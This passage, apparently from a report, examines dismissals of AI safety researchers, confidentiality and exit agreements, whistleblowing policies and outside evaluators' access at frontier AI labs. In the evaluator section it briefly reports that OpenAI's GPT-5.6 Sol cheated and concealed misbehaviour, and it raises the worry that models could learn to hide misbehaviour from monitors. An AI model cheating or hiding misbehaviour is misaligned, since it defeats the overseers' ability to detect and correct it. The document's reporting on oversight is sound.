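OpenAI dismissed Pavel Izmailov at the same time as Aschenbrenner. Izmailov was working on AI reasoning and had earlier spent time on the safety team. He appears never to have given his side in public. Hemmadi (2024) noted in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* that OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about either man.

News outlets guessed at the details. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* pointed out that OpenAI had recently had only one major leak, about a reasoning project called Q*, and suggested that the two men might be connected to it. Gizmodo later wrote that both had leaked to journalists, and credited The Information, which had reported that nobody knew what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner's account involves three researchers and no journalists. There is no such account for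 Izmailov, so a search for his name still turns up an accusation that may be entirely wrong.

OpenAI might have protected him better by describing the alleged leak, whatever its reason for not doing so. An accusation of sending a planning document to three academics would harm most researchers' careers much less than an unexplained accusation of leaking.

### Three departures from Google

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, and several colleagues submitted a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google told her to retract it. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), she asked a vice president for an explanation and said that if there was no further discussion, she would plan to resign after a transition period. Google replied that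 it could not meet her demands and accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

Whether she resigned or was fired depends on how one reads her conditional offer to leave. She had proposed to leave later if Google refused her conditions, but Google made her leave at once, citing an angry email she had sent to an internal group for women in research. Fortune (2020) reported that Google called this behaviour "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". An employer that is merely accepting a resignation has no need to find fault with the person leaving, so "fired" seems the more natural description.

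Gebru and Google also disagreed about the review of the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Gebru's email alongside one to staff from Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division. Dean wrote that reviewers received the paper a day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing anything, and had then waited two months for their comments. Both accounts could be true, because telling staff about a paper is different from giving them a draft. Dean also wrote that someone had approved the paper for submission before the reviewers finished, so Gebru and her colleagues had permission of a kind, which Google later withdrew.

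Outsiders can judge this case better than most because they can read the paper. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained a copy within days, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared the following March. Google objected to the paper's quality and to how it was submitted, but did not accuse Gebru of revealing secrets.

In January 2021 Google locked Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, out of its network. Google said its systems had detected that an account had copied thousands of files and shared them with several external accounts, according to Fortune (2021). It dismissed her a month later. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google accused her of taking material that included confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell announced the firing on Twitter and did not respond to a request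 for comment from Reuters (Dave and Dastin, 2021).

This accusation is far more specific than those OpenAI made against Aschenbrenner or the three researchers in 2026, and if true, it would justify dismissal at most companies. But Google did not say who owned the external accounts, which matters because an employee who copies files to her own account has done something different from one who sends them to a competitor. Press reports at the time said that Mitchell had been using scripts to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. If so, she faced a problem common to people who suspect mistreatment at work. The evidence is on the employer's computers, and copying it may give the employer stronger grounds for dismissal than it had before.

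Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, is the person in the table whose disclosure is least in doubt. In 2022 he became convinced that Google's language model LaMDA was sentient. He wrote in June that Google had put him on paid leave in connection with "AI ethics concerns" he was raising, according to CNN (2022). While on leave he posted conversations with the model online, and Google dismissed him in July. Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient* quoted Google's reply that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews and that his claims were "wholly unfounded".

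Few experts agreed with Lemoine about LaMDA, and he had plainly made internal material public. Google could have had a good case against him even if he was sincere. Google's wording is useful for understanding later cases. It said Lemoine had violated "clear employment and data security policies", which is almost what OpenAI said about its three researchers in 2026. Readers learn very little from such a phrase, because a company can use it truthfully about someone who put transcripts on the internet but can also use it about an employee who denies sharing anything confidential.

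### Disputes in which nothing leaked

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed erotica on ChatGPT, part of an "adult mode" that Altman had announced in October 2025. OpenAI dismissed her for alleged sex discrimination in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency. TechSpot reported that OpenAI said the dismissal was not due to any issue she had raised.

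The order of events is especially weak evidence here, because objecting was a large part of her work. A head of product policy will usually have opposed one of the company's products in the previous few months, so almost any dismissal, fair or unfair, will come soon after an objection. It would help to know whether her colleague complained before or after she began to oppose adult mode, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar complaints. Some of this may never become public, because the colleague also has a claim to privacy.

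AI companies also have disputed dismissals that have nothing to do with safety. In January 2026 Mira Murati, who runs the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, dismissed her co-founder Barret Zoph two days after he and two others pressed for him to have more power over decisions. Newswav's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* reported that Murati told employees there were problems with his performance and conduct. If Zoph had been a safety researcher asking for slower development, many people would have taken the timing as proof of retaliation.

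Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI may eventually produce better evidence. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a senior position. He claims that he repeatedly complained about the safety of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to company leaders. Kim sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California court in June 2026, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. The companies did not immediately comment, and no ruling appears to be public.

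Kim says he raised his complaints only inside the company, so xAI can't easily answer him by pointing to a leak. He also says that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored Musk. If so, Kim was asking Ba to follow the owner's instructions, which would make insubordination an unlikely reason for his dismissal. The circumstances of the lawsuit are a reason for some caution. Kim filed it three days before SpaceX's planned stock market flotation, when the company had most reason to want it settled, and he had just become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about the risks he says he raised. Neither fact makes his account false, and xAI's emails from that September may still come out in court.

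### Whether companies treat other leakers the same way

Technology companies also dismiss people for leaks that have no apparent connection to safety. In February 2025 Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. Accounts of internal meetings and unannounced products had been reaching the press. Meta said leaking was against its rules whatever the employee's intent.

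When a company accuses a safety researcher of leaking, that may be the real reason for the dismissal. A large company may dismiss 20 people at once for leaking, and few outsiders learn their names. If safety researchers share confidential material with outsiders about as often as other staff do, some of them will lose their jobs under the same rule without being singled out.

But Meta's number can't show that companies enforce the rule evenly, because it leaves out employees who shared similar material and kept their jobs. The conduct also differs, since Meta was evidently worried about the press, whereas Aschenbrenner says he sent a draft to fellow researchers for comments. If people at OpenAI really did that all the time, then the company either dismissed many others nobody has heard of, or tolerated the practice in others and punished it in him. He told Patel that a few dozen former colleagues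 all reacted to his story with disbelief. This is some evidence that OpenAI singled him out, although he chose whom to ask and they heard only his version.

Izmailov's dismissal might have been a useful comparison if OpenAI had disclosed what it accused him of sharing. He worked on reasoning, was less outspoken in public than Aschenbrenner, and lost his job on the same accusation. If he had shared something as harmless as what Aschenbrenner shared, that would suggest OpenAI applied a strict rule to everyone. If he had passed technical secrets to a journalist, the two dismissals would have little in common.

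Aschenbrenner complained that Altman said similar things about timelines in public, but a chief executive can usually authorise his own disclosures. A researcher may therefore be leaking if she writes something the chief executive is allowed to say. This is normal under confidentiality rules, but it means an employee can't defend herself just by showing that her bosses also talk about the subject.

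### Dismissals that never become public

These cases are a poor sample of all dismissals. Companies rarely announce that they have fired a researcher, so the public mostly learns of a dismissal when the employee protests or somebody tells a reporter. Izmailov's name came out only because an unnamed person told The Information about the dismissals, and that disclosure may itself have been a leak.

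Suppose a developer dismisses ten safety researchers for breaking confidentiality. Seven of them know they did and leave quietly to look for other jobs. An eighth was really dismissed for criticising the company, but she accepts a settlement that forbids her to discuss the dismissal. The other two complain in public. Outsiders see only two disputed dismissals and may conclude that such accusations are usually doubtful, even though at least seven of the ten were sound. They also don't learn of the eighth researcher's complaint, which was perhaps the strongest.

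The missing cases therefore bias the record in both directions, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger. Money also influences who speaks. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he didn't want to sign the agreement that came with it. Someone with debts or a family to support might have signed, and Patel's listeners would then not have heard about the memo.

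Counts of dismissals also leave out people who resign. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and warned about AI in social media posts that reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave. A count of dismissals could make a company whose worried staff resign look more tolerant than one whose worried staff stay and argue.

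## Confidentiality agreements and company rules for raising concerns

Employees of frontier developers normally sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, then work under internal rules about which colleagues may know what. When they leave, the company may ask them to sign another agreement, and it may hold shares of theirs that make refusing expensive. Aschenbrenner, who had already signed a confidentiality agreement, gave up equity worth nearly a million dollars to avoid signing a second agreement when he left.

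### The agreement signed on hiring

Confidentiality agreements in the technology industry typically define confidential information as almost anything about the business that isn't public. The employee promises not to disclose it, or use it for anything except her job, during and after her employment. She can still criticise the company using public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 without signing any exit papers, wrote afterwards that he was not completely free to speak because the agreement from his first day still bound him.

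A company can enforce the agreement by suing for damages or by asking a court to order the employee to stop talking. It may not want to do either when the secret is safety information, because it would have to explain to a judge what the secret was and why it mattered. Dismissal is quicker and, under at-will employment, needs no proof. But people still fear being sued. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote in June 2024 that employees might fear "being fired and sued for damages" for a disclosure, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

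The definition of confidential information is so broad that it covers both a transcript in which a model deceives its testers and the recipe for training the model, though a competitor would learn little from the transcript compared with the recipe. Safety staff who deal with outsiders depend on a vague exception for disclosures made as part of their job. A few laws override these agreements for reports to officials, but staff who share information with an evaluator can usually rely only on the exception.

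### Need-to-know rules

Companies also restrict what employees may tell each other. They label documents by sensitivity and limit the most sensitive ones to people whose work requires them. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI used a system called "tenting", under which staff working on its o1 model had to check that a colleague also had access to the project before discussing it in shared office space.

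Such rules protect secrets from spies and careless colleagues, but they can also keep information about a safety problem from someone who would recognise it. Suppose Dana wants to know whether her broken monitor matters for the model launching in nine days. The one person who could tell her may be working on that model, and she may not be cleared to ask. The risk also depends on who decides what is secret. A team that classifies its own system's test results can restrict an embarrassing result as easily as a valuable one, and people without access won't know there is anything to object to.

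Security staff enforce these rules with access controls and logs. Some of OpenAI's rules appear in the current version of its Raising Concerns Policy, published in January (OpenAI, 2026). The policy lists kinds of misconduct that staff should report, including improper access to systems, mishandling restricted data and "using non-approved communication channels".

The last of these rules is relevant to the Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. If OpenAI had not approved Signal for discussing work, the rule would partly support the company's claim that its policies were clear. The rule on improper access is less useful for judging Wang's case, because she says the company gave her the access.

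### Permission that nobody wrote down

Dana had answered the evaluator's follow-up questions a dozen times before the company called her thirteenth answer a leak. Her manager had once told her to give the evaluator whatever it needed, but he may remember the conversation differently, may not have had the authority to approve such sharing, or may have meant the monitor's error rates and not the transcripts. Many confidentiality agreements recognise only written consent, so Dana could be in breach even if her manager confirms what he said.

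If the company sued her, she could cite the twelve earlier answers as evidence that it had accepted this practice. But it can dismiss her without suing, and then that evidence helps her only if she has a legal claim of her own. An informal practice therefore protects an employee while the company approves of it, and is least useful when she has told an evaluator something the company dislikes.

Korbak and colleagues rely heavily on custom in their letter. They write that Korbak upheld norms that had governed OpenAI's work with outside organisations "since its early days". In its published policy, OpenAI counts "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct but doesn't explain who can authorise a disclosure or whether a manager's spoken approval is enough. It may do so in its employee handbook or security policies, which the public can't read. Until it releases them, nobody outside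 the company can check how clear the rules were on authorisation, the point that mattered most to Korbak and Balesni.

A company's public promise to work with evaluators does not give any particular employee permission to send them a particular document. In late September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies committed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days later, and treats this as a contradiction. The timing is awkward, but someone still had to turn the promise into instructions for employees, and if OpenAI really was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, it had not finished doing so.

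Dana could protect herself by emailing her manager before each answer and waiting for a reply. This would be sensible but slow, and her manager might refuse a written request that he would have approved in conversation.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. This non-disparagement clause covered even criticism based on public facts. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, risked losing their vested equity.

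AI companies pay staff partly in shares or similar units, which employees earn over several years. Units already earned are "vested", and people generally think of them as wages for work they have done. OpenAI was threatening to take back vested units. This differs from the severance pay that employers often offer in exchange for a promise not to sue or criticise, because an employee who dislikes those terms can turn down the extra money.

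Under OpenAI's equity documents, a departing employee would lose her vested units unless she signed a release of claims, a promise not to sue, within 60 days. A new recruit who noticed this requirement would probably have thought it routine, but the release she received years later also contained a non-disparagement clause. Piper reported that OpenAI gave some people only a week to sign it.

OpenAI also had power over people who kept their units. Because the company was private, its staff could not sell on a stock exchange and mostly had to wait for a "tender offer", in which the company arranges for investors to buy. OpenAI decided who could take part, so by excluding someone it could make their equity nearly worthless to them for years without cancelling any of it.

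Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign the agreement, though he expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. The New York Times later valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million. The public knows about the agreement largely because he refused, since people who had signed couldn't safely mention it.

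Altman responded on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to do this and bore his signature. Chief executives often sign long documents without reading them closely, so Altman may not have known about the provision. But OpenAI staff were writing to departing employees about their equity, so other people at the company must have known how it was using the provision.

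Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, even if they had not signed. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, records that OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from future contracts. OpenAI released former staff from existing clauses except where it had also agreed not to criticise them.

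OpenAI's defence that it never cancelled anyone's equity is weaker than it sounds, because a threat that persuades nearly everyone to sign and keep quiet doesn't have to be carried out. The agreement was also secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. While the agreement was in use, their lack of public criticism was therefore poor evidence that they approved of how OpenAI handled safety.

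In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would give up the power to keep critics out of tender offers. The company replied that it had never cancelled vested equity, which didn't answer the question. But CNBC had reported in June that OpenAI planned to treat current and former staff alike in future tender offers.

As far as outsiders can tell, these are no longer OpenAI's standard terms. Korbak, Balesni and Wang publicly criticised the company about a week after it dismissed them, which would have cost them a lot of money under the old agreement. The confidentiality agreement from their first day presumably still binds them, and may be one reason their letter gives so little detail about what they shared.

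Other companies still use non-disparagement clauses and sometimes enforce them. In March 2025 Meta relied on a 2017 severance agreement to obtain an emergency order against its former executive Sarah Wynn-Williams. The order, from an arbitrator (a private judge provided for in the contract), told her to stop promoting a memoir critical of the company. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but undermined by its "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

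### The complaint to the SEC, and Anthropic's own clauses

In July 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The SEC pays informants a share of some of the fines it collects, and its rules forbid companies to obstruct people who want to report to it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, relaying a Washington Post report, says the complaint alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements could penalise workers who went to federal regulators and made them give up their right to those payments.

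Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the agreements also appeared to require staff to ask the company's permission before raising concerns with regulators, while OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent such reports. Both could be true, because if a contract forbids disclosure to any third party and makes no exception for officials, a cautious employee will assume that it covers them, whatever the company's lawyers intended. One of the whistleblowers told the Post that the contracts sent a message that the company didn't want its employees talking to regulators.

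The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted on the complaint, so the complaint's claims remain allegations. OpenAI's current terms are the opposite of those the complaint described. Under its 2026 policy, staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not tell the company first.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. After a public accusation on the forum LessWrong, co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted there in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had left it unclear whether people could reveal that they had signed.

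This practice was milder than OpenAI's, since an Anthropic employee who refused to sign would have lost only severance pay. But it was just as hard for outsiders to see, and Anthropic began changing its contracts only after the uproar over OpenAI's. In October 2024 it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out its safety commitments, that any future non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause itself. Anthropic can still forbid other criticism, and it isn't obvious whether a complaint about, say, a military contract would count as a safety concern.

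### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, Kokotajlo and Hilton among them, and two had worked at Google DeepMind, one of whom had also been at Anthropic. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. TechRepublic summarised the letter as a request for whistleblower protection and "a culture of open criticism". It asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

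1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, so long as they protect trade secrets.
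4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI told reporters that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous hotline. No frontier developer appears to have adopted all four principles. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly met the first by changing their exit terms. They have only partly met the second, because an internal hotline, even an anonymous one, doesn't carry concerns to an independent organisation.

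The third principle is hard to apply because the letter didn't propose anyone to decide whether material like Balesni's edited documents still contained a secret.

The fourth principle is the most contentious because it would protect some leaks. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They accepted that people should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. A company could reasonably object that this lets one employee decide both that the process has failed and that the secret is worth revealing, and that a disclosure can't be undone. But if the company alone judges its process, it will seldom conclude that the process has failed. The second principle was meant to make such cases rare by giving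 staff a knowledgeable outsider to consult, and the companies' reluctance to provide one makes the fourth principle harder to dismiss.

### Dana's memo at OpenAI

OpenAI first published its rules on raising concerns in October 2024, in a three-page document (OpenAI, 2024). The 2026 version is thirteen pages long and covers contractors and interns as well as employees. If Dana had worked there, the company would have preferred her to start with her colleagues and managers, on the grounds that safety questions are hard to judge without context. If that failed, she could have gone to the Compliance team or reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. OpenAI states that it cannot use the line's metadata to identify anyone. But few people maintain the monitor, so anyone who read a two-page memo about it with transcripts attached might guess who had written it.

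The next step would depend on how the company classified the memo. The company treats intentional breaches of its safety policies as "misconduct", and Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security would normally lead an investigation, gathering documents and interviewing people. The investigator would discuss the findings with a few colleagues, such as those in human resources, and then agree the outcome with "the appropriate manager". Dana could expect an acknowledgement within two business days and usually an update within 30 days. If her complaint was about retaliation, someone might check on her about a month after the case closed.

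An unintended flaw would more likely count as an "AI safety concern", which Compliance would review with subject-matter experts. The policy doesn't require these experts to come from elsewhere, so they could be the colleagues whose work she was questioning. The reviewers could refer the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review, so the launch might well come first.

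The review is also not a formal investigation, according to OpenAI. It is meant to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, Compliance may close the matter, even if Dana still thinks the decision is reckless. The two employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in had already warned people with the power to act, so a review of this kind might have found nothing wrong.

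There is a case for designing the channel this way, because safety researchers often disagree in good faith about risks, and a compliance officer is in no position to overrule the head of research on whether a model is ready. But this design works best when executives haven't heard about a danger, and can do little once they know about it and have decided to go ahead.

OpenAI offers no appeal. Dana could report again through the Integrity Line, but the Compliance team that runs the line also oversees the reviews. She has no guaranteed route to the Safety and Security Committee, which hears of a concern if Compliance or someone else decides to pass it on.

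The policy names only public authorities as outside recipients, such as the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general. Newspapers and evaluators such as METR are not public authorities. An appendix for staff in the European Union says the law may protect disclosures to the media or civil society groups in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. Dana's colleague in Dublin might therefore have legal protection for such a disclosure that Dana lacks in San Francisco.

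This may help explain how OpenAI can deny punishing people for raising concerns while Korbak says it dismissed him over his contact with METR. Telling METR about a problem is not one of the policy's channels for raising concerns, so a company lawyer could treat it purely as a confidentiality matter. The policy's ban on retaliation also covers any action intended to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith, but an employee relying on that part would have to show what the company intended.

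### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because it covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy but not other kinds of wrongdoing. Anthropic also has a broader internal policy against retaliation, summarised on its *Voluntary Commitments* page. In late 2025, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that this broader policy also protected external reporting, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

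If Dana worked at Anthropic and the RSP contained the promise to monitor all agents, her memo would be a report of suspected non-compliance. Under the RSP that took effect in October 2024, staff could send such reports, anonymously if they wished, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic promised to investigate them and to send any about the officer's own conduct to the board. Sending those to the board was a useful safeguard against the most obvious conflict of interest, but the policy gave employees no right of appeal if the officer rejected their reports.

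A channel for reporting breaches of the RSP also depends on what the RSP contains, and Anthropic writes the document and can change it. The 2026 *AI Safety Index* criticised its third version for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development. An employee who believed that Anthropic ought to pause might have been able to report a breach under the old version but not under the new one, even though the danger was the same.

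Google DeepMind can't be compared on these points because it has not published its policy. Google's public code of conduct directs staff with concerns to managers, human resources or an ethics and compliance helpline, and forbids retaliation. Dana could learn from the code where to send the memo, but an outsider couldn't learn whether anyone with technical knowledge would read the memo, how soon she would hear back or what she could do if she disagreed with the answer. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a survey of the reporting systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands placed Google among the bottom three, though the survey was not about AI safety.

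### The campaign for published policies

Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German organisation that hosts AIWI, announced a campaign in July 2025 to get frontier developers to publish their whistleblowing policies and then evidence of how well they work. At the time only OpenAI had published one. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI and Anthropic said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer. Anthropic partially published its policy within weeks. By January 2026 xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still published nothing.

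Companies would run little risk by publishing their policies for raising concerns, since a description of who reads complaints is no use to a competitor. Staff can presumably read their own employer's policy already, but some are afraid to be seen looking. One person told AIWI in an anonymous survey that it felt uncomfortable to ask about the procedures, and a former insider reported that managers were automatically told which of their staff had taken the training on internal whistleblowing. These two accounts may not be typical. Publication would at least let people read the policies at home, or before taking a job.

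AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer and finds that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI thinks the larger role for Compliance reduces the influence of the legal department, whose lawyers must act in the company's interest and not the whistleblower's. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is from executives. It also warned that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding beyond what statutes already require, because employment contracts in the United States usually preserve the employer's right to dismiss at will.

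AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, and its founder, Koch, has sharply criticised OpenAI over the October dismissals, which makes AIWI's praise in January more credible. The contrast between the praise and the criticism also shows how hard it is to predict from a written policy what will happen to someone in a real dispute. Nine months after OpenAI published the most comprehensive policy in the industry, Korbak and colleagues wrote that they feared its employees no longer knew where they stood.

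AIWI's suggestion that raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation should be treated with some caution. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people try their own company first. Even among those who won awards from the SEC, about three-quarters had done so, according to figures AIWI itself quotes. If nearly everyone who reports a concern starts internally, nearly all victims of retaliation will have done so too, even if that route is no more dangerous than others.

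In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+, while xAI failed. OpenAI scored below Anthropic despite publishing a fuller whistleblowing policy, but the grade covers more than openness. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, including each company's track record and the quality of its policy, and the fourth concerns company structure. The reviewers gave one grade for all four, so a reader can't tell how much the exit-agreement affair lowered OpenAI's. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, four months before the dismissals.

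Neither AIWI nor the institute can yet judge these systems by their results. AIWI asks companies to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and what share of the people who made reports have since left. No frontier developer in its comparison does so, so outsiders can't distinguish a company that acts on most safety concerns from one where the people who raise them leave.

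## How outside evaluators get information, and what they may publish

An outside evaluator normally signs a confidentiality agreement before a developer shows it anything that isn't public. So even when an employee has permission to tell the evaluator about a problem, the evaluator may not be allowed to tell anyone else. How much the public learns depends on terms the two organisations negotiated before either knew what the evaluator would find.

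### The parts of an evaluator's agreement

The outside evaluator and the developer first have to agree on the question. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI limits its pilot to the company's internal alignment evaluations, the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour in its models. A small team can finish a project this narrow. But readers can easily mistake a good result on a narrow question for a good result on the company as a whole, and the developer has a say in choosing the question.

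Evaluators and developers also have to agree on which models and records the developer will share. Evaluators particularly want checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and versions without the usual safeguards. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a version with the safeguards removed, and access to the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such conduct would probably catch worse. But it warned that if later models misbehaved less, it would need deep access to internal systems to tell whether they had improved or had learned to hide their misbehaviour.

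Transluce will have somewhat more access. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of OpenAI models, including at least one that the company uses only internally, and read many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can ask for more during that time, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

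Some agreements also let evaluators interview employees. Interviews matter because evaluators see only the records they think to request, and an engineer may know of more relevant ones. The developer usually wants to know which employees are being interviewed, and may want to choose them.

OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who will work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. A company could misuse this power to keep out a known critic. But evaluators who hold a developer's secrets are an obvious target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

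Not all outside evaluators take payment. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Transluce is taking no fee for the pilot, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and supply devices and a workspace. METR also takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

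An evaluator that refuses a fee avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but still has another, because it needs the developer's permission to examine internal systems and the developer can decline to invite it back. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, though the two have not finalised the details. Transluce therefore has some reason to avoid annoying OpenAI in its first report, however honest its staff are.

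The agreement also sets out the developer's rights over the draft. The developer may be able to approve the whole report, remove particular information, or only see the report before it is published. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But METR also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

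METR had looser terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers. METR explains in the report that participants received a draft a week before publication as a notice, not as a request for approval. They could still redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, which made a right to approve the text less necessary.

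OpenAI has a redaction right, so it can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise has editorial control, and it may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also raise concerns directly with the committee. OpenAI's published policy does not guarantee its own staff a direct route to the committee.

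Contracts can also strictly limit what evaluators publish, even when a finding contains no secrets in the ordinary sense. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. They defined confidential information to include the output of any model that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date, and they counted versions and snapshots as models. An evaluator that found something alarming in an early checkpoint might therefore have had to keep it confidential even after the finished model came out. The terms of the agreement were also confidential, so an evaluator needed permission to disclose these restrictions.

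### METR's six days on site

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in examined only how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It did not cover whether executives had ignored warnings about monitoring, which transcripts of the agents' work could not have shown. The three investigators had six days on site, which is very little time to discover that a set of records is incomplete.

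OpenAI probably had considerable legal power over the resulting report. Two months earlier, METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block some conclusions, and the company probably asked for at least as much control over an investigation of its worst security incident. It still allowed an embarrassing report to appear. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about the incident to the US Senate in September, so lawmakers also benefited from the visit.

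Korbak's disputed contact with METR took place during this investigation. An agreement between two organisations can specify which documents visitors may open, but it is much harder to specify what an employee may say when a visitor asks what a document means.

### Employee-like access, as promised and as delivered

In September 2026, the heads of several frontier developers called for slower development of the most advanced AI and proposed placing evaluators inside the companies as a first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to how they train, evaluate and deploy their models. Anthropic pledged this first. Altman followed on 12 September, and Korbak, Balesni and Wang later asked OpenAI to keep his promise.

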